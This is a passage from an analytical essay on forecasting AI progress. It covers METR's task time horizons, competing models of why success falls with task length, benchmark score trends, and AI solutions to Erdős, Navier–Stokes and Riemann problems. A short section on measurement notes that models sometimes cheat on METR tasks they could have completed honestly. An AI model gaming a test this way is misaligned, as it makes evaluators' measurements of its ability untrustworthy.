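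The original version, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. In a 56-minute task, the person works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. The longest take up to 30 hours.

METR first asked people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so two successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable human times.

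METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure. For each model it fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here h is the model's 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

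For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025, h was about one hour, and each doubling of task length halved the odds of success. The odds were even at one hour, 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 15 minutes, so the model's 80% horizon was 15 minutes. At four hours the curve gives odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

### The 2025 result

The best models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. Across all the models METR tested, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates between tasks.

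The fit is so close partly because the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000. Over such a wide range, even a rough measure of difficulty would put most tasks in the right order.

The 50% horizon had doubled about every 207 days since 2019, rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at nearly the same rate.

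### Newer models and longer tasks

In January 2026 METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones and changed its testing software. For the same models, these changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or by about 20% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year means doubling about every three and a half months.

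The newest horizon estimates are the least certain. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 it put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, METR has little data for estimating the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

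Frequent cheating can also make a model's measured horizon too short. METR scores an attempt as a failure if the model cheats, but models sometimes cheat on tasks they could have completed honestly.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) announced an update from METR in November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks.

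### Whose hours count

The length of a task depends on who does it. When METR gave outside contractors some problems from its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would. A one-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take only 3 to 12 minutes for someone who already knows the code. The gap is probably smaller for a month-long task, since a newcomer has time to learn the code.

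METR's times also leave out failed attempts, which creates a selection effect. On the tasks longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If five people finish a task in four hours each and five others give up after eight, the average successful time is four hours, but dividing the total hours by the number of successes, as with the locks, gives 12.

This matters more for very hard tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but that doesn't make it a seven-year task for a skilled mathematician, because most mathematicians who tried would never have finished.

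*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with these uncertainties included. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the doubling time stays the same.

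The doubling time would change if the error depended on task length. For example, METR may have had more skilled people do the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### Why models fail more often on longer tasks

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, first suggested that a model has a constant hazard rate, meaning that it has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task then has a 25% chance on a two-hour task and 12.5% on a three-hour task. We would expect this if a task were a chain of similar steps and one mistake ruined the whole attempt.

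In February 2026, Ord gave up this explanation in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a curve on which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/h)^k). The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and changed little as models improved. Newer models did better because their hazard rate was lower throughout a task.

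Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a different explanation. A longer task is more likely to contain a very hard part, and Hilton treats the hardest part as the difficulty of the whole task. Hilton represents the task and the model as two sets of random numbers, and the model succeeds if its set contains the largest number.

Suppose the task gets n random numbers and the model gets m, and the model succeeds if it has the largest. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the model's chance of success is m/(m + n). Hilton assumes that n grows in proportion to the task's length, so the chance becomes h/(h + t). The Bradley–Terry system for rating chess players uses the same formula, since a player's odds of winning equal the ratio of their rating to their opponent's. Here the two players are the model and the task, and a task twice as long has twice the rating.

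This formula is METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1. Hilton found that the β values from METR's data for 14 models ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, with most a little under 1. Errors in the human times would flatten the curve, which could explain why most values are below 1.

The table shows what each explanation implies for a model with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard rate | Falling hazard rate (k = 0.6) | Hilton's rating |
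|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |

The constant hazard rate gives much lower success rates on long tasks than METR's logistic curve or Hamilton's curve, which give nearly the same rates. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but the difference is too small to show which is right. The two curves differ greatly on very short tasks. Ord says that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's, so nobody knows how long a task these AI models can do with near-perfect reliability.

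Hamilton estimated k at 0.37 for people. If a person and a model both had a 50% horizon of one hour, the person would complete an eight-hour task about 22% of the time and the model about 9%. This may be because people are better at recovering from mistakes. But the human data combine people of different ability, which alone would make the hazard rate appear to fall, as it did in the pool of easy and hard problems. The same could be true of the models' curves, since some tasks are harder per minute than others.

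Hilton pointed out that the constant hazard rate model leaves out recovery from small errors, and the rating model leaves out failures on the easier parts of a task. Ord suggested combining the two, so that an AI has to pass a series of steps of varying difficulty. Hilton thought the data were probably too noisy to fit the combined model.

Long tasks may be hard for AI because they have more steps, in which case a model mainly needs to become more reliable. Greater reliability would help with a job like the Bun port. But if long tasks are hard because they tend to contain one very hard part, human time gives forecasters only a rough guide to difficulty, as it did for the sensitivity conjecture.

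### Tasks of the same length

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models completed it, then compared that difficulty with the time humans need for the task. Longer tasks were clearly harder overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty was almost unrelated to human time. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

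They also looked at repeated runs of one model on one task. If every run had the chance of success that METR's curve gives for a task of that length, about 60% of these sets would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So when a model completes half of the tasks of a given length, it often completes some of them nearly every time and fails at others nearly every time, which must be due to differences other than length.

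One researcher, with support from METR, looked for factors besides human working time that affect how often models succeed at a task. GPT-5.4 entered the environment of each of METR's longer tasks and graded the task on about 25 yes-or-no factors, including whether a model could easily check its own score, whether the task resembled common training data and whether it needed new ideas. The researcher then calculated how far the success rates of four recent models were above or below what METR's curves predicted from human working time, and looked for factors that explained the differences.

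The three factors that the researcher had named in advance as the most promising had small and uncertain effects, and one effect went in the opposite direction from the one expected. In the wider set, the only factor that was statistically significant in the expected direction was whether a model could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. It was only just significant, and on only one of three measures.

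The researcher still believes that models are much better at some kinds of software task than others, and attributes the result mostly to the method and the data. METR's tasks all have automatic scoring, so they may be too similar to show the differences. GPT-5.4 may have graded the tasks badly, and the researcher checked only some of its grades. Yes-or-no answers also lose information. Some tasks relied on websites that had changed since people did the tasks, and cheating may have hidden real patterns.

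METR's 2025 paper did find such a pattern. Its researchers rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The two results are compatible, because the studies used different factors, models and methods. But nobody has found a simple list of task features that accounts for most of what human time leaves unexplained.

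### Price and other measures

An alternative to working time is the price that someone pays for the work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test uses about 1,400 freelance software jobs from the website Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. A job's price was only weakly related to how hard it was for AI models. Like Erdős's prizes, a price partly reflects how much someone wants the solution, and a client may pay a lot for an easy fix to an important program.

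Some researchers propose tracking several measures of difficulty. They argue that a good measure for forecasting should be easy to interpret, follow a steady trend, and be possible to estimate before AI can do the task. It should also explain most of what makes a task hard, and they doubt that human time does. If it did, a clearly specified two-hour task and a vague two-hour task would be equally hard for AI. If vague tasks are harder and a test contains few of them, its time horizons will overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in ordinary work.

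Their portfolio would record several facts about each task, including how long it takes a human, what someone would pay for it, and what help a person gave the AI. They most favor measuring the combined cost of human and AI labor. People increasingly refuse to do long software tasks without AI, so unaided human times are hard to collect. Measuring combined cost lets people work as they normally would, and it counts an expert's hour as worth more than a beginner's.

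However, the cost of a task would fall as AI gets cheaper, even if the task stayed the same. The researchers suggest keeping separate sets of tasks for different dates. They also admit that a forecast based on eight measures would be harder to understand than one based on hours, and probably less robust. Nobody has yet shown that the proposed portfolio predicts AI progress better than human time does.

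### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for faster recent growth and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

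Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already looked much too low. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take people. She gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 completed, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

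Her new guess was more than 100 hours of human working time by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. She thought models had already passed 100 hours on some very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler.

Cotra also questioned whether one person's working time is the right measure for such long tasks. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several workers, because each step depends on the one before. They can divide a month-long project more easily, and they almost always divide projects that take years. A colleague of hers therefore made the proposal mentioned earlier, to use a large team's calendar time instead.

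Suppose a project would take one person 800 hours, but a team of 20 could finish it in 60 hours of work each. The team would spend 1,200 hours in total, 400 more than the person working alone, because its members have to coordinate. If hours per team member are the better measure of difficulty for AI, a group of AI models that can each handle 60-hour tasks might complete the project, even though one person would need more than 13 times that long. Time horizons measured in solo hours could then rise sharply without an equally large increase in ability.

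The Bun port fits this idea well, since much of the work could be done file by file. A mathematician's year of work on a hard conjecture may be impossible to split up, and Cotra suggests it as a possible example of a task that really is a year long. She also doubts that models could complete every large project by dividing it up, because planning a six-month project so that workers don't need to understand the whole might itself take two months.

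METR's older data can't show whether solo time or team time is the better measure. Its tasks ranged from one second to about 20 hours, and Cotra says the two measures were very similar over that range.

### Other kinds of work

Adam Scholl makes a more basic objection in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, the essay that compares Shannon's five years with Amundsen's three. He argues that tasks can be hard in ways that share no common unit. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand takes physical effort, persuading a leader to end a war takes influence over people, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes new ideas. All three would take a long time, but progress on one wouldn't necessarily help with the others.

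Scholl adds that METR's tasks have precise instructions and automatic scoring. To score a task automatically, someone must already know what a correct answer looks like, which tends to make the problem easier. AI companies can also train models on such problems. Both effects would make models look more capable on METR's tasks than they are at work that has no clear test of success.

One commenter on the essay treats the trend as an observed pattern that doesn't need a theory of difficulty to support it, and cites METR's finding that models improved at a similar rate on messier tasks. Scholl agrees that a measure can be useful without describing anything fundamental. Another commenter answers that knowing the rate isn't enough, because forecasters want to know when AI will have particular abilities, such as inventing new science.

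Forecast dates depend heavily on both the current time horizon and how fast it grows. Suppose the horizon for some kind of work is a tenth of the horizon for software. If both double every four months, that work lags software by about 13 months. If the horizon for that work grows more slowly, the lag gets longer every year.

Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. METR found that horizons were increasing in several other fields, but at different rates. For tasks that involve understanding videos, it found only a weak link between human time and AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 paper in which Mertens and colleagues also found only a weak link across a broad range of paid work.

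METR's November update suggests that models' abilities vary even within AI research. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI models, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can do. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's tasks are closer to ordinary work than METR's tests are, but the data cover only five months. As the models improved, staff may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would slow the measured growth.

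This evidence supports using human working time to predict the order in which AI models master tasks of the same kind. If two well-specified software tasks take a skilled person 10 minutes and 10 hours, AI models will almost certainly become reliable at the 10-minute one first. If the tasks take 5 and 20 minutes, human time is little help in predicting which comes first.

Human working time gives much less support for predicting dates across different kinds of work. Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours for software and 10 minutes for some other work, and the shorter horizon doubles every eight months. A model can already do most eight-hour software tasks, but it won't have even odds on an eight-hour task of the other kind for almost four years. A forecaster who knew only how long the two tasks take a person would predict the same date for both.

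## Tests and open problems chosen to be hard for AI

Researchers can also give AI models problems that the models currently fail and see how long the failures last. Four well-known tests published since 2025 don't fit the expectation that models will take longest to master the tests with the lowest first scores. That expectation follows if a low score means that a problem is far beyond AI.

### Low first scores

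Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions written by experts in more than a hundred subjects. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. Both are very hard for people, but the two ARC tests aren't. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver plays unfamiliar games without instructions.

The last column of the table shows how quickly the odds of success doubled. Percentage points would hide early progress, because a rise from 0.5% to 1% doubles the odds but adds only half a point.

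| Test | Best early score | Later score | Time between | Odds doubled about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.4% (early 2025) | 61.4% (autumn 2026) | 20 months | 6 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About 4% (March 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 11 months | 7 weeks |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months | 6 weeks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 5 months | 3 weeks |

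ARC-AGI-3 had the lowest first score and the fastest progress, while Humanity's Last Exam had the highest first score and the slowest progress. Four tests are too few to show that low first scores lead to fast progress. Scores also rose faster on the newer tests, so the launch date may matter more than the first score.

Difficulty for people doesn't explain the pattern either. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, and ordinary people can also do ARC-AGI-2. Few people could solve even one Tier 4 problem outside their own specialty, yet the odds doubled at about the same pace on Tier 4 as on ARC-AGI-2.

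A model's first score on a test can be low because of how the designers chose the questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) describes trying each proposed question on several leading models and rejecting those that the models could answer. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 proposed questions, and the roughly 800 it fails become the test. Its initial score is zero because the test includes only questions it failed, but the same model would get about 160 right if it tried again.

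Flawed questions can make a test take longer to solve. FutureHouse, a nonprofit research group, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If 15% of all the official answers were wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%, and a score of 61.4% would be nearly three-quarters of that maximum. Even with this adjustment, the odds would have doubled only about every five months, still the slowest rate of the four tests.

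FrontierMath had errors too, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 42% of its problems across all tiers and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The early score of 5% and the later score of 97.6% therefore come from different sets of problems. Removing seven problems could hardly have raised the early score above 6%, but correcting wrong answers may have made a bigger difference.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. On the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. Whether ARC-AGI-3 was saturated in under six months therefore depends on which harness is used.

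### A difficulty score for every test

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability C, and each test gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the test is

σ(a × (C − D)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If D is 150 and a is 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, and one with a capability of 160 should score 88%.

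A computer fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. If an old model has a score only on test X and a new one only on test Y, they can be compared through a third model that has scores on both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing the capabilities of two models at 130 and 150.

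With these difficulties, models master harder tests later almost by definition. A test gets a high D because only the most capable models do well on it, and the most capable models are usually the newest. The order in which models mastered the tests helped determine the difficulties, so it isn't independent evidence that difficulty predicts dates.

A forecaster could make a real prediction by calculating D from the scores up to some date and then extending the trend in capability. This would check whether AI progress is steady and whether one number describes a model well enough. But the method only works once models have taken the test, and the estimate of D is weakest when they have only just begun to score.

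On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a score of 0.5% means that a × (C − D) is about −5.3. The test's difficulty is then 53 points above the model's capability if the slope is 0.1, but only 11 points above if the slope is 0.5. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so the best models would take three and a half years to reach a 50% score in the first case and about eight months in the second. They took about five months. A score of zero would have been even less useful, because it gives only a lower limit on the difficulty.

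The harness can also change the fitted difficulty. With a slope of 0.2, Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 imply difficulties about 32 points apart, or roughly two years of progress.

To avoid this circularity, someone has to judge how hard the problems are before AI systems try them. Mathematicians have done this for some open problems, which also have no known answers to leak.

### The Erdős problems that AI solved

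AI's first successes with Erdős problems mostly came from finding old solutions. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 looked too straightforward to still be open. He asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. He and a colleague then used it to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mainly by searching the literature.

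On January 4, 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. They had learned not to tell the model that a problem was unsolved, because it made little progress when they did. In May they and several professional mathematicians published a solution to problem 1196, one of their more significant results. Quanta Magazine reports that most of the early results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though AI companies had better models.

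OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture that same month was the first AI solution to a really famous Erdős problem. Adamczewski and Bloom name two others, problems 146 and 183, that had also been the subject of many papers, unlike the mostly obscure problems AI had solved until then. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom estimates that by August 2026 AI had solved only about three to five problems as significant and difficult as those on his list.

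In Bloom's judgment, the solved problems differ from the unsolved ones mainly in how much attention they had received. Age and prize money distinguish them less well. The unit distance problem was 80 years old, and problem 1, which Astra also settled, dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of all. Erdős had offered $500 for each. Nobody seems to have published a count of solved and unsolved problems by prize or by number of earlier papers, so a more precise comparison isn't possible yet.

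Problem 1 also shows how a long search can fail because people believe the wrong answer. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that in such a set of n numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as you like, so every earlier attempt to prove the conjecture was bound to fail.

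### The same 68 problems for every model

The FrontierMath Erdős trial measures success rates better because Adamczewski and Bloom count the failures. In the main run, Astra refuted one of the 68 conjectures for $218 and proved another for $247, taking about 15 hours on each. Bloom had picked both as especially hard, so neglect is a poor explanation for why they had stayed open.

The 3% score depends on the budget. Astra also refuted problem 1 in the main run, but it spent $405, so the solution didn't count. With a limit of $500, its score would have been 4%.

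Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved five conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. The conjectures can't all have had the same 3% chance per attempt, because the chance of six successes out of six on problem 74 would then have been less than one in a billion. For Astra, a few of the conjectures were easy, a few were uncertain, and most may have been out of reach.

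Extra attempts also brought diminishing returns. The main run cost about $20,000 and solved two conjectures, or about $10,000 each. The further attempts cost about $200,000 and solved three more, or about $67,000 each, although some of that money went on re-solving the first two. A mix of easy and hard problems would produce the same pattern.

The trial required proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Formalizing a proof in this way adds work that has little to do with finding the idea. The original proof for the unit distance problem was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of an advanced result that the paper could cite. Astra may have found correct arguments for other conjectures and run out of money before it could formalize them.

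A fair test of human difficulty ratings would run the same model with the same budget on Bloom's 68 conjectures and on a random sample of the problems he passed over. Nobody seems to have published such a test. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that an AI agent had resolved 9 of 353 Erdős statements (2.5%). Those statements weren't chosen for difficulty, and the rate is almost the same as Astra's 3%. But Astra is a newer model, so the similar rates don't show that the two sets are equally hard. The nine statements come from only seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled four of those.

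A quarter of Bloom's 68 conjectures had been settled by late October, about two months after he chose them. Epoch AI reports that a single OpenAI release settled many of them. Bloom's website can't yet show whether the easier problems were solved sooner. Its count of solved problems rose by only 11 between early September and October 17, which suggests that the site is slow to record new solutions.

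### What others have checked

That release, on October 6, contained 722 manuscripts with 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The ratio of groups to problems, 9%, isn't a true success rate, because one group can cover several problems and some results are only partial progress.

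OpenAI published Lean versions of many of the proofs and said that more would follow. It also said the average computing time was equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, it didn't release the prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim that a single AI agent solved these problems from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model. A Lean proof can show that a result is true, but not how much human help or computing it took.

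The most famous of OpenAI's claims concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that such a flow can stop being smooth in a finite time.

The proof uses an outside force on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but many mathematicians also want to know what happens without one. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI says it has settled two of the four official statements, either of which would resolve the prize problem. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. Three days after the announcement, the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time reviewing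 the proof. Under its rules, a proof must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians before the prize is awarded.

On October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The result therefore looks sound, but the computer may not have checked the written argument.

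The version without an outside force is less certain. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper claiming that the flow can break down in that case too. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that they hadn't yet released a data file needed to check a key step.

OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved the existence part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists confirmed on November 10 that the Lean proof addresses the right question, though they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The other part of the problem, the mass gap, remains open.

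The Riemann hypothesis now has a certified proof as well. Alpöge released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code and credited Anthropic's Claude with much of the work. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by volunteers in the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs accepted the proof. Mathematicians have not yet read and understood the whole argument.

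### Which attempts people hear about

People rarely announce AI's failures, as Tao complained, so these successes don't show how often it fails on similar problems. When OpenAI announced ten results from Astra in August, a company researcher acknowledged the model had also failed on other major problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out that OpenAI didn't say how many.

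Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Announcing only the 23 improvements would have made the system look far more successful.

People also choose problems that look within reach. Sawhney tried problem 339 because it seemed too easy to be open. DeepMind's 353 statements were the ones volunteers had already written in Lean, which favors problems that are easy to state formally. Another Epoch AI test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses only problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding a graph with a certain property. Most mathematical questions don't have such answers.

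The choice of which problems to try AI on can make human difficulty ratings look like better or worse predictors than they are. If people try AI only on easy-looking problems, the solved ones will look easy even if AI could have solved harder ones. If a company instead spends heavily on famous problems, the solved ones will look hard while easier ones stay open because nobody tried them.

### Difficulty or neglect?

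One common explanation for which problems AI solves is that difficulty for humans still determines the order, and AI systems reach harder problems as they improve. The other is that many long-open problems were never very hard and only needed someone to work on them.

The landmarks of 2026 fit the first explanation. AI systems solved the obscure problem 728 in January, the unit distance problem in May, a version of Navier–Stokes in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Most mathematicians would probably have ranked those four in the same order, from easiest to hardest. Results on FrontierMath: Open Problems also fit. Epoch AI grouped those problems by mathematical significance, and The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported in August that AI had solved none in the top two groups.

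But the effort rose with the difficulty. Barreto and Price used a public chatbot, while OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes and spent millions of dollars on computing. The dates partly reflect when companies decided to pay for an attempt. OpenAI says it made its large-scale attempt only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved a Millennium Prize problem, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

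Less famous problems also did not follow the order of difficulty. On October 17, at least 580 Erdős problems that Bloom had left off his list of the hardest were still marked as open. Some of those labels are probably out of date, and some of the problems may be harder than they look, but it is unlikely that hundreds of them are harder than the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who expected AI to solve the easier problems first would have been badly wrong about many of them.

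Neglect explains the early Erdős results well and fits part of what happened with Yang–Mills. OpenAI's proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, sees no obvious obstacle in Balaban's program except that it was very complicated. He says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

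In other cases, a problem may have remained unsolved because nobody had asked a model the right question. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi points out that after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results, people got two other models to reproduce one of them in ordinary chats. But those people had the advantage of already knowing that a model could solve the problem.

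Neglect can't explain every case. Mathematicians had studied most of Bloom's 68 conjectures for decades, yet a quarter of them were resolved within about two months. The Riemann hypothesis was also well known, although International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear way to begin. In that case the difficulty caused the neglect, so counting the hours people spent on a problem wouldn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

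Erdős problems come mostly from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in many other areas of mathematics. Two problems that mathematicians consider equally hard may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for AI if they come from different fields.

A problem's difficulty for humans seems to be a rough guide to the order in which AI solves problems that get similar attention within one field, but it has been a poor guide to the time between solutions. AI systems solved Problem 728 and the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven months apart, although the two problems had very different reputations.

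The mass gap could provide another test. Witten guesses that it is "pretty far off." He thinks that AI had Balaban's work to build on for the existence proof but has nothing comparable for the mass gap. He bases his guess on this lack of a known approach rather than on the problem's age or fame.

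## Whether experts can tell which tasks AI will do last

Experts often judge how hard a task will be for AI, as Witten did with the mass gap. Some apply general rules about what suits a machine, while others predict dates in surveys. We can compare some of these judgements with what AI later did.

### Moravec's paradox

The best-known rule is Moravec's paradox, which holds that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he recalls that it surprised researchers in the early 1970s, when they first attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs for pure reasoning already worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

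His explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors survived for hundreds of millions of years by seeing and moving well, so large parts of the brain evolved to do both very efficiently. We don't notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are bad at it, but we couldn't see how bad until we had computers to compare ourselves with.

Moravec also estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. Computers had been getting a thousand times more powerful every twenty years, so they would need about forty years to improve a millionfold. He therefore expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040.

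He expected the first general-purpose robots much sooner, between 2000 and 2010, and thought they might clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients. No such robots were in use by 2010. He seems to have underestimated the difficulty of robotics even though he had warned others about it.

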